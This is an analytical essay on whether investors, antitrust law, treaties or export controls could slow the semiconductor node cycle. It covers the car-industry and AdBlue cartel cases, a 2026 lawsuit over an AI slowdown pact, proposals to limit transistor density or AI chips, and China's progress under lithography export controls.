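A shareholder who owned only chip makers might gain from a longer node cycle. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two firms together earn 4 more when both go slow than when both go fast. But a broad fund also owns companies that buy chips, such as Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft. If slower progress cost those companies more than 4, a fund that owned the same percentage of every company would lose money overall. In Goettler and Gordon's simulation of a complete stop to innovation, buyers lost about 40 percent of their consumer surplus, which suggests that the cost to customers could be large.

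ASML's shareholders would probably lose as well. If TSMC saved $10 billion by buying fewer new machines, and half of that would have been profit for its suppliers, a fund that owned all of them equally would gain only $5 billion. The investors most likely to support a slower pace are therefore those who own large parts of the chip makers and little of their suppliers or customers.

Such investors could elect directors who want higher returns on capital, tie executives' pay to those returns or demand larger dividends. They would find it hard to cut off TSMC's funding, because it could pay for new fabs from its own sales. In 2025 its gross profit was about $73 billion and its capital spending was $40.9 billion. Intel and GlobalFoundries were more exposed to investor pressure because their foundries were losing money. So investors can stop a weak firm more easily than a strong one, but stopping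 a weak firm removes a competitor and leaves the leader free to continue.

Investors would also have to keep others from paying for a rival. Customers would have a reason to fund one if TSMC slowed down, and Nvidia, a TSMC customer, agreed in 2025 to buy shares in Intel. Governments may invest for reasons other than profit, as the United States has done with Intel. Suppose a rival spent $30 billion on fabs and research and then took a tenth of TSMC's 2025 sales. At TSMC's gross margin, it would earn about $7 billion a year in gross profit and recover the money in a little over four years.

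A newcomer would probably struggle to break a slowdown. Mubadala spent more than $20 billion over ten years on GlobalFoundries, which was never the first to reach a new node, and TSMC's customers need several years to move a design to another manufacturer. Financing Samsung or Intel would be quicker, because both already have advanced fabs and nodes in development. Shareholders who wanted to slow the leading edge for many years would therefore need enough influence over TSMC, Samsung and Intel to stop any of them from breaking the slowdown.

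## Would competition law allow an agreement to slow down?

Chip makers planned their technology together for more than twenty years, openly and with government officials taking part. They could do this because US competition law is more lenient towards joint research than towards most other agreements between rivals. An agreement to hold research back would not get that leniency.

### What made the roadmap lawful

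The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Anyone who loses money because of an illegal agreement can normally claim three times the loss.

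Before 1984, firms that wanted to do research together could not be sure which test a court would apply. The US Congress settled this in the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, which requires courts to judge joint research by whether it is reasonable and to consider how it affects competition in research itself. Partners that lose a case owe only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, if they told the government who they were and what they planned to do, and did so within 90 days of signing their agreement. Flamm writes that the Act "undoubtedly played an important role" in making the roadmap feasible, because SEMATECH, which ran it, was a registered consortium.

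The Act does not cover an agreement that restricts a partner's other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect the partners' secrets or the results of their joint work. SEMATECH's members could pool their work on the 250-nanometre node, for example, but the Act would not have protected a promise not to work on the 180-nanometre node until 2001. Such a promise would not automatically be illegal, but the firms would face the ordinary tests and triple damages.

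Congress extended the protection to joint production in 1993 and, in 2004, to organisations that set technical standards. The amended law, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, still excludes agreements that divide up a market or restrict what a partner makes on its own. Chip makers would also gain little protection by having a standards organisation publish a slower schedule. The 2004 change limits the damages that the organisation might owe, but companies that help write the standard can still owe triple damages.

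### Car makers that held a technology back

The closest precedents for an agreement to delay a technology come from the car industry. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for obstructing pollution controls since 1953. From the 1963 models onward, the car makers had fitted all their cars with a device that fed unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. According to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*, the government alleged that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. It also accused them of using a patent-sharing agreement to limit what they paid outside inventors.

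According to the court's account in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the government alleged that the firms had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing the equipment. The firms denied this. Chrysler argued that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government said it wanted.

The two sides settled in October 1969. The car makers paid no fine and admitted nothing, but they accepted limits on what they could do together. A later version of the settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), barred them from any agreement to delay the devices or "restrain individual decisions as to installation dates", but still allowed lawful joint research. Under the same terms, chip makers could work together on a new node but could not agree on the earliest date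 to introduce it.

Because the firms settled, no trial established whether they had agreed to wait. Private plaintiffs sued over the same conduct, but they conceded that the case did not involve proof of any specific delay, as the judge noted in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973).

The European case ended with large fines. Many diesel cars clean their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue, which removes nitrogen oxides. A car with a small tank has to use AdBlue sparingly or refill often. Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). They also exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. The Commission concluded that the carmakers had the technology to clean exhaust better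 than the law required but had avoided competing to do so.

The EU treaty explicitly forbids agreements that limit technical development. The Commission classed the carmakers' agreement on emission cleaning as a restriction "by object", as EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* explains. This meant it did not have to prove that the cars had become dirtier. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the others. Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) notes that these figures include a 20 percent discount because the legal theory was new, a discount chip makers would be unlikely to get now.

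BMW argued in a press statement, *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (Rebstock, 2021), that the talks were meant to get the oil industry to build a refilling network, that the car makers had discussed these aims openly with their trade associations, and that the talks had not influenced BMW's products. BMW had built larger tanks than the working groups agreed on, and it says the Commission acknowledged this, but it still had to pay a fine. Chip makers often beat the roadmap's targets too, but the BMW case suggests that beating a shared target would not protect a firm if the target was illegal. However, BMW agreed to settle, so no court tested its arguments.

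The Commission also listed joint work that it saw no reason to pursue as an infringement. The firms had focused their shared research on one type of cleaning system, which was acceptable because each remained free to develop others. They had standardised the filler neck so that any AdBlue pump or bottle would fit, and had prepared a common position on future emissions laws. Much of the work on the roadmap was similar, such as coordinating the change to larger wafers and identifying unsolved problems.

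### Can firms argue that less competition is safer?

Chip makers might say they were slowing down to protect the public. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger people. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

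The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Under the rule of reason, a court can consider whether an agreement helps competition, but not whether competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. The engineers could have tried to defend their rule by showing that it made the market work better, but not by arguing that the market was harmful.

Chip makers could try a permitted kind of argument, that a longer node cycle would keep more equipment suppliers in business by giving them more time to recover their costs. A court would then probably ask whether chip makers could achieve this without delaying new nodes. Intel, TSMC and Samsung helped pay for ASML's research in 2012 to get new machines sooner, which suggests that they could.

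EU law allows a wider range of benefits to count. Under Article 101(3) of the treaty, an agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is necessary for that benefit.
- It leaves a substantial part of the competition in place.

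Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* says that agreements between competitors on sustainability can be lawful when they are good for competition, but that firms cannot use them as cover for a cartel. For example, an agreement on when to start using larger wafers might be lawful if it made chips cheaper.

An agreement to slow the node cycle would be harder to justify. It would delay technical progress, so the firms would need to point to some other improvement. The consumers who must benefit are mainly the people and companies that buy the chips, and they would pay more for each transistor. A safety benefit would go to the public at large, most of whom have no part in these purchases. The agreement would also cover every firm at the leading edge, although they could still compete on price and quality. The firms could make the safety argument in Europe, but they would probably lose.

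### Four ways for chip makers to slow down

Chip makers' legal risk would depend on how they slowed down. The table applies the rules and cases above to four possibilities.

| What the firms do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides separately to slow down | Lawful | Lawful |
| They publish a joint forecast that anyone may beat | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, if they do not share their own product plans |
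| They adopt a slower target together | Risky, and similar to the delay alleged in 1969 | Probably unlawful, and similar to the 2021 case |
| They promise to wait, with inspections and penalties | Probably unlawful, perhaps per se | Unlawful unless it meets the four conditions |

A firm can slow down on its own for almost any reason, even if it expects its rivals to follow. GlobalFoundries broke no competition law when it stopped developing its 7-nanometre process. But if several firms slow down at the same time, they could be sued, as the three DRAM makers were after they reduced output in parallel.

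Forecasts carry the least legal risk when they describe the whole industry. The roadmap's planners asked firms when they had started production at each node, which revealed little about what any of them would do next. Exchanging plans for future nodes would be riskier, because each firm could then delay its own without fearing that a rival would soon overtake it. BMW said that by settling, it had accepted that its talks involved "excessive transparency".

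The same target could be lawful or unlawful depending on why firms chose it. The 1999 roadmap scheduled the 130-nanometre node for three years after the 180-nanometre one. That gap was defensible as an estimate of how long the engineering would take, and firms remained free to go faster. If the planners had chosen it to get more years of profit from their existing factories, it would have looked much more like the delay the US government alleged in 1969.

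US courts usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se, and a binding agreement to slow new nodes might count as one. Chip makers could argue that it would limit only how fast they introduce new nodes, not how many existing chips they make. But Felstead's description of output restrictions includes limits on developing products or making them available, and a promise to delay a node limits both.

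The damages could be large. Suppose an agreement stretched the node cycle by half, so that transistor cost fell by 5 percent a year instead of 7, roughly as in the estimate for today's nodes. If prices followed costs, buyers would pay about 2 percent too much in the first year, 4 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. If buyers who could sue in the United States spent $100 billion a year on these chips, the damages over three years would be

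**3 × (0.021 + 0.042 + 0.062) × $100 billion ≈ $37 billion**

To win that much, the buyers would have to prove how quickly new nodes would have arrived without the agreement. That would be hard, since Flamm could not separate the causes of the faster cycle in the 1990s even with years of data. The European Commission could fine the firms without proving this. EU law caps its fines at 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales, or about $12 billion for TSMC in 2025, twice what TSMC spends on research in an average year.

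The US and the EU can both apply their competition laws to agreements made abroad that affect their markets, so signing the agreement in Taiwan or South Korea would not avoid these risks.

Competition law also makes it harder to keep such an agreement together. As explained earlier, a slow pace is more stable when firms can check each other's research. But written commitments, inspections and penalties would also give prosecutors strong evidence against the firms. Leaving them out would reduce the legal risk, but it would also make it easier for a rival to speed up its research in secret.

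### The dispute over slowing AI

Companies that develop advanced AI face the same problem, and a lawsuit over it has already begun. Felstead wrote his analysis in June 2026, after the AI developer Anthropic said it would probably slow or pause its work if its competitors verifiably did the same. He examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would pause work on similar models until it was safe to continue.

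According to Felstead, the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to pausing. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal pact could be illegal per se. Under an intermediate arrangement, each company would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run tests and order pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

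He thinks a court might be more lenient than in the engineers' case, because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Chip makers would find that argument harder to use. A new node is not dangerous in itself, and they could not cite a failed test as their reason for stopping. They would need a longer argument, that cheaper transistors lead to more powerful AI and that more powerful AI could cause harm.

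On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for these companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and claim that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

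According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking the government for regulation.

Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements. In effect, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They will have to show that the companies committed to slowing down, not just that they said everyone should. The suit was eleven weeks old in early December 2026, and its allegations were still untested. If TSMC's chief executive called for a longer node cycle and his counterparts at Samsung and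 Intel agreed in public, chip buyers could bring a very similar case.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, writing in the essay that the government did not need to join the companies' safety talks but would have to give them a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one. The complaint quotes both men.

US officials have responded skeptically to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. In September, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached both Congress and regulators seeking a broad exemption. "Moat-digging" means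 protecting a company's position against newcomers. That suspicion would apply at least as strongly to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, since a slower cycle would let them earn more from the factories they already own.

Some antitrust specialists also doubt that an exemption is needed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller is less hostile to the companies' aims but argues in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities should get special protection. The contributors considered whether existing law already accommodates cooperation on safety or regulators need to give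 clearer guidance.

Guidance would help firms judge which cooperation the federal government is likely to challenge. But it would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, and Felstead expects the fear of years in court to discourage companies even from agreements that might be lawful. He considers legislation the cleanest solution. If a law required every developer to stop at a certain point, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals.

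## Could governments slow it where firms cannot?

A law that set the earliest date for a new node would remove the antitrust risk of waiting, and the government could also punish a firm that moved sooner. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a fine of more than 2 for going fast would make waiting the better choice for both firms.

But the three firms at the leading edge are based in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. If only one government imposed the fine, its own firm would fall behind the other two. Each government would face much the same choice as its chip maker, unless all three acted together or the countries that supply the firms' machines slowed all the firms at once.

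### The case that states could do it

Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, first written in 2012 and revised since, makes the fullest argument for slowing the trend on purpose. Branwen compares two possible routes to machine intelligence, copying a human brain in software and writing an AI from scratch. Copying a brain would probably take more computing power, so slower hardware would make it more likely that an AI written from scratch came first. Some people think copied brains would be dangerous. Branwen asks whether a slowdown is feasible and does not try to prove that it would be desirable.

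The argument starts from the fact that a small number of companies and very expensive factories make most of the world's chips. One objection is that regulation would drive production into smaller plants that are harder to control. Branwen replies that costs fall so steeply with volume that small plants could not compete. GlobalFoundries' later failure to make 7-nanometre production profitable at a planned 15,000 wafers a month supports this. Branwen adds that if production did split up, chips would become more expensive and improve more slowly, which is what the regulators wanted.

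A secret fab would also be hard to hide. One plant that Branwen describes used 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity, and Intel expected building a single fab in Arizona to take about 10.5 million hours of work. Illegal drugs are much harder to suppress because people can make them in small laboratories, often with century-old methods.

The trend had lasted about 60 years by 2012, but according to Branwen, nobody had seriously tried to stop it. Governments had paid for chip research, and the main chip-making countries had avoided major wars at home. Even a fragile trend would have looked steady under those conditions, so the record doesn't show whether this one could withstand an attempt to stop it. Branwen adds that governments have abandoned advanced technologies before. Ming China ended its great sea voyages, and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms.

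Later evidence partly supports this reasoning. Moore's law continued despite Intel's long delay at 10 nanometres, so trouble at one leading firm need not stop it. But we can infer little from this about the effect of a rule that applied to every firm at once.

Branwen concludes that a coalition of states could slow the trend by withdrawing research subsidies, regulating fabs and penalising firms that disobeyed. Small groups could not do this because they have no power to license factories or fine companies. If research stopped, existing fabs would still become a little more efficient, but Branwen expects the resulting price cuts to run out quickly.

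Branwen also concedes that a slowdown would do great harm. Computing power would stay more expensive than it needed to be, which would hurt poorer countries and makers of small, cheap devices most. Many businesses have planned on chips continuing to improve. Branwen writes that "any delay in economic growth also kills", and that a slowdown would need a very solid justification, which the essay does not offer.

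### Technical ease and political ease

Critics of the essay accepted much of its account of the factories but doubted that governments would ever agree to use their power this way. Countries had struggled to limit carbon emissions together, and a country that kept improving its chips while others stopped would gain an advantage. If some countries instead banned imports of better chips, buyers would have a reason to smuggle them in. Governments also use advanced chips in their own armed forces.

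The dispute centres on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Branwen argues that only eight countries had acquired them 67 years after Hiroshima, though people once expected every capable country to do so. Several countries had given up their weapons or programmes. New nuclear states also tend to build bombs much cruder than the best American and Russian designs. Defying a ban on chip development would be harder still, because a country that wanted to continue Moore's law would have to start at the leading edge and keep advancing it. Branwen cites a 2003 report on the US chip industry, according to which even the Pentagon probably could not keep its own fab up to date for more than a generation or two without help from commercial firms.

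The critics replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had succeeded because it suited the five countries that already had the bomb. It let them keep their weapons and helped them stop other countries from getting any. Many of their allies were content to rely on American protection. A treaty against better chips would instead require the leading countries to give up their own progress.

A defender of the comparison answered that countries have less to gain from breaking a ban on chips than from building a bomb. A country keeps the bomb it builds, but most of the benefit of a cheaper chip goes to its buyers, who are often abroad. This argument applies more to ordinary sales than to military uses, and it leaves out the tax revenue and jobs that make governments compete for fabs.

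Branwen seems right that a few states could keep latecomers away from the newest chips, but the critics have the better case in doubting that the leading states would restrain themselves. The essay describes a discouraging precedent. In the first years of the Cold War, when only the United States had the bomb, one proposal was to give a world government sole control of nuclear weapons. The United States chose an arms race instead, although the danger was far more obvious than any danger from faster chips.

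Branwen also thought China unlikely to join, because its government depends on economic growth and distrusts international agreements. The essay mentions an earlier proposal by a writer named Berglas to make faster computers illegal. Berglas later decided that restricting hardware would not work.

### A limit on transistor density

The more recent *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* (Burns, 2024) proposes a legal limit on how densely manufacturers may pack transistors. Burns, who works on science policy, thinks the industry has pursued density for its own sake and then had to solve the problems it caused. For example, closely packed transistors get hot and have to be cooled with fans, copper pipes and liquid. He proposes that the industry aim instead for "computational sufficiency", meaning as much computing power as people need and no more.

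Burns thinks a limit would save energy, lower costs and make room for new companies. He does not expect existing firms to adopt one voluntarily, but he sees a possible starting point in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to disclose their models' estimated energy use.

The claim about energy is the weakest part of the proposal. By Burns's own figures, the number of calculations a computer can do with a given amount of electricity doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, and every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. Even at the slower rate, the same work would take about a twentieth as much electricity after ten years:

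**2^(10 ÷ 2.29) ≈ 21**

Burns accepts that much of this came from packing transistors more tightly, but calls it a coincidence and thinks a direct effort to save energy would have led to different designs. That may be true, but a limit on density would trade a working source of savings for one that nobody has tried on the same scale.

A density limit would be fairly easy to check, because a laboratory can buy a chip, cut it open and measure the transistors under a microscope. But the laboratory would discover a violation only after the chip was on sale. Firms could also obey the limit and still put more transistors into each product, by using larger packages or stacking several layers of silicon, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count transistors per layer, per package or per computer. Burns does not propose a number for the limit or choose among these ways of counting.

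### Treaties that would restrict chips

The most detailed treaty proposals of the past two years come from people who fear that AI could escape human control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor training above 10²².

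To enforce this, it would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips in a monitored facility. Factories could still make AI chips, and people could still use existing AI systems.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that would dismantle existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country that later broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries time to respond. They chose the milder one to preserve the benefits of current AI.

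One reason MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement gives for restricting research in some sensitive areas is that better hardware makes a dangerous system easier to train. But the restrictions Scher and colleagues describe are aimed mainly at AI algorithms and research that would undermine monitoring.

Under a related draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but sales of chip-making equipment would not get the same presumption of approval. A fab can produce chips for many years, far longer than the few years an AI chip stays useful. The drafters worried that a country might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. If monitoring proved impossible, they would fall back on banning the production of new AI chips entirely.

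These treaties would mostly control who makes and uses AI chips, so they would affect capacity more than the pace of chip improvement. Even the fallback ban would not cover other chips, and makers of phones and personal computers have usually bought much of the early output of a new node. TSMC could therefore still introduce its next full node, A14, for them, though with fewer customers to share the cost. Controls on chipmaking equipment would affect the pace more directly, and governments have already tried them on one country.

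### How the export controls work

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, according to TechSpot. The next year the Dutch government blocked a planned sale, and no EUV machine has gone to China since. In late 2020 US export controls cut off Huawei, the Chinese phone and network company, from TSMC. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers and the only customer for its first EUV node.

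In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, design software and chip-making equipment. The Netherlands and Japan, home to other essential suppliers, introduced their own controls. ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026) summarises the stated aims as slowing China's military modernisation and keeping the lead in AI.

These governments were slower to restrict the older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of them are immersion machines, which put a thin layer of water above the wafer to focus the light more sharply. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). The Dutch government has required licences for immersion machines since September 2024, but Chinese firms can still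 get at least one model.

In April 2026 members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act to close this gap. It would ban selling immersion machines to five leading Chinese companies and servicing machines they already own. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. The bill had not become law by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

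### What China can make without EUV

China's most advanced process is N+3, from its largest foundry, SMIC. It appeared in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut the processor open and compared it with a chip TSMC made on N6, an improved version of its 7-nanometre process.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
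|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbouring gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |

(The gate distance for N+2 is calculated from the shrink that Ahmad and Wagner report. A standard cell is the small block of transistors from which designers build logic circuits.)

Multiplying the two dimensions gives a rough measure of area. By this measure, N+3 takes up about 5 percent less space than N6 and 18 percent less than SMIC's previous process, N+2. The same area therefore fits about 1.22 times as many transistors as it did with N+2, and TSMC expects almost the same gain from A14. SMIC took about two years to make this step, so it is still shrinking its transistors at a respectable rate, though from a much earlier starting point.

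SMIC does this by printing each fine pattern in several stages, as Intel did at 10 nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner infer that its machines first print lines 128 nanometres apart to make the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current. Further steps turn each line into four, 32 nanometres apart. SMIC's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's new 18A process, but Ahmad and Wagner warn against reading much into this single measurement.

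SMIC also compares better on density than on other measures, such as energy efficiency. One of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20 percent more integer arithmetic than Huawei's fastest core, which SMIC makes, and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work for the same electricity. The difference comes partly from Apple's better designs and partly from manufacturing.

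Outside estimates of SMIC's yield are poor and out of date. In mid-2025 an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen believed that fewer than 20 percent of the chips from SMIC's trial "5.5-nanometre" line worked, according to Lapedus, in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*. An earlier report, Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, put SMIC's prices 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's and its 7-nanometre yield at less than a third of TSMC's. If customers pay by the wafer, those two figures would make each working chip more than four times as expensive:

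**1.45 × 3 ≈ 4.4**

SMIC has probably improved since then. But Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that China's advanced fabs would not be viable without government subsidies, and that experts quoted in October 2026 doubted that further progress without EUV would make economic sense.

China also cannot make enough of these chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this a more immediate problem for Chinese AI companies than chip design. A second foundry group, Hua Hong, reportedly planned to start a 7-nanometre line by the end of 2026, with an initial output of several thousand wafers a month, which would be small compared with leading-edge fabs.

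### How long is the delay?

heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes SMIC's N+2 process as reputedly a close copy of TSMC's 7-nanometre process. N+2 reached the market in 2023, five years after TSMC's version. SMIC's N+3 process still falls well short of the 5-nanometre process that TSMC introduced in 2020, so by the end of 2025 SMIC was more than five years behind. SMIC's co-founder Xie Zhifeng rates Chinese logic chips more highly, as equal in performance to the 7- and 5-nanometre levels.

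The controls may not have caused the whole gap. Samsung and Intel could buy all the EUV machines they wanted and still fell behind TSMC. Nobody knows how well SMIC would have used them.

How large the gap will be depends on when China can build its own lithography machines. A state-owned company in Shanghai planned to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers around 130 a year. The first machines are for testing, not volume production, and still contain Japanese parts. The *Financial Times* compared an earlier version of the machine to a model ASML introduced in 2008.

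EUV is further away for China. In early 2025, a laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype that produces EUV light, but it had not printed a chip by August 2026. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. China also lacks mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, and Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* names this as a major obstacle.

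In October 2026 a start-up, Langdao Silex, showed another light source and promised to bring it to market in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Korean specialists who suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and persuade the United States that its controls are pointless.

Forecasts of when China will succeed differ widely. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports the view of the bank's analysts, and Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026) reports that of the head of Zeiss.

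| Forecaster | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | – | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Machines not yet ready for commercial use by 2030 |
| UBS | Volume production in two to five years | No viable machine within a decade |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale use in the mid-2030s | Large-scale use in the late 2030s |
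| Head of Zeiss | – | About 15 years behind |

Forecasters disagree about when China will have EUV in large part because they count different things as success. ASML took 13 years, from 2006 to 2019, to get from experimental machines to volume use. If China printed its first EUV chips in 2028 and then took as long, it would reach volume production in 2041. UBS puts China's lithography programme roughly where ASML was in 2004, which also gives 2041 at ASML's speed. Low and colleagues expect volume production somewhat sooner. China can learn from ASML's solutions and has strong state support, but it has to develop many parts that ASML could buy from experienced suppliers.

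The forecasts for immersion machines are harder to reconcile, and they matter sooner. These machines would let China make far more 7-nanometre chips without imports, even if it could not move on to better ones.

### From one country to the whole industry

The controls confirm much of Branwen's argument. A few governments have kept China, a rich and determined country, several years behind the leading edge without its consent and without inspecting its factories, mainly by controlling a few suppliers. But the controls left SMIC enough older machines to keep improving, and Chinese fabs reportedly maintain some of these machines with outside engineers and grey-market parts.

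The same governments never tried to slow the leading edge. They wanted to stay ahead of China, and while SMIC was working on its versions of the 7-nanometre process, TSMC went on to 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. The critics' point about the nuclear treaty applies here too, because the countries imposing the restriction were not giving up progress themselves.

Suppliers could also bear the loss of Chinese sales more easily than the losses from a general slowdown. China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025 and about 20 percent in 2026. Yet ASML raised its forecast for total revenue in 2026 to between €43 billion and €45 billion, because customers elsewhere were buying more. If governments stopped it from selling better machines to anyone, no other customers could make up for the loss.

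Unlike a fine in a single country, licences for machines could hold back all the leading chipmakers at once. If the Dutch government withheld a new ASML machine from everybody, neither TSMC, Samsung nor Intel could use it to overtake the others. They could still work around the missing machine for a while, as TSMC did at 7 nanometres and SMIC is doing now.

The controls have also given China a reason to build its own suppliers. Chinese fabs bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic companies in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. They must now buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity at home, which guarantees customers for Chinese lithography machines even if ASML's are better. China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2019, but the controls made this policy more urgent. In March 2026 several of the industry's leaders still called Chinese toolmakers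 "small, fragmented, and weak".

This effort limits how long other countries could slow the leading edge without China. Branwen's essay mentions a Chinese processor designer's forecast that China would catch up with Intel by about 2031, which now looks too early. TSMC took about six years to get from its first EUV chips to 2 nanometres. If China starts using its own EUV machines in volume in 2038 and then progresses at the same pace, it would reach today's leading edge around 2044. A coalition of the other chip-making countries could therefore hold back for more than a decade before China overtook it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team similarly argues that a treaty against superintelligent AI could work without every country joining, if its members controlled advanced chips, fabs and cloud computing.

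That coalition would have to include the United States, which has so far used its influence over suppliers to stay ahead. If the US government delayed Intel's 14A node, it would also hold back a company it partly owns.

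## How much would slower chip improvement slow AI?

A coalition that controlled the supply of chip-making machines could perhaps hold back new nodes for a decade. AI progress would slow much less, because developers can also buy more chips, design better ones and improve their algorithms.

### Where AI's computing power comes from

The computing power that AI companies buy depends on how much they spend and how much each dollar buys:

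**computing power bought = spending × performance per dollar**

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of figures from a research group that tracks the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. Growth in spending must account for the rest:

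**2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68**

Spending therefore grows about 68 percent a year and accounts for a little over half of the doublings. This split is rough because the two trends start in different years and Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows between 36 and 66 percent a year.

Much of the extra money buys more chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them, by Epoch AI's count. That was about 65 percent more than in the quarter before, and their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was only about 21 percent more powerful. Growth in the number of chips depends on capacity, such as how many factories TSMC has built.

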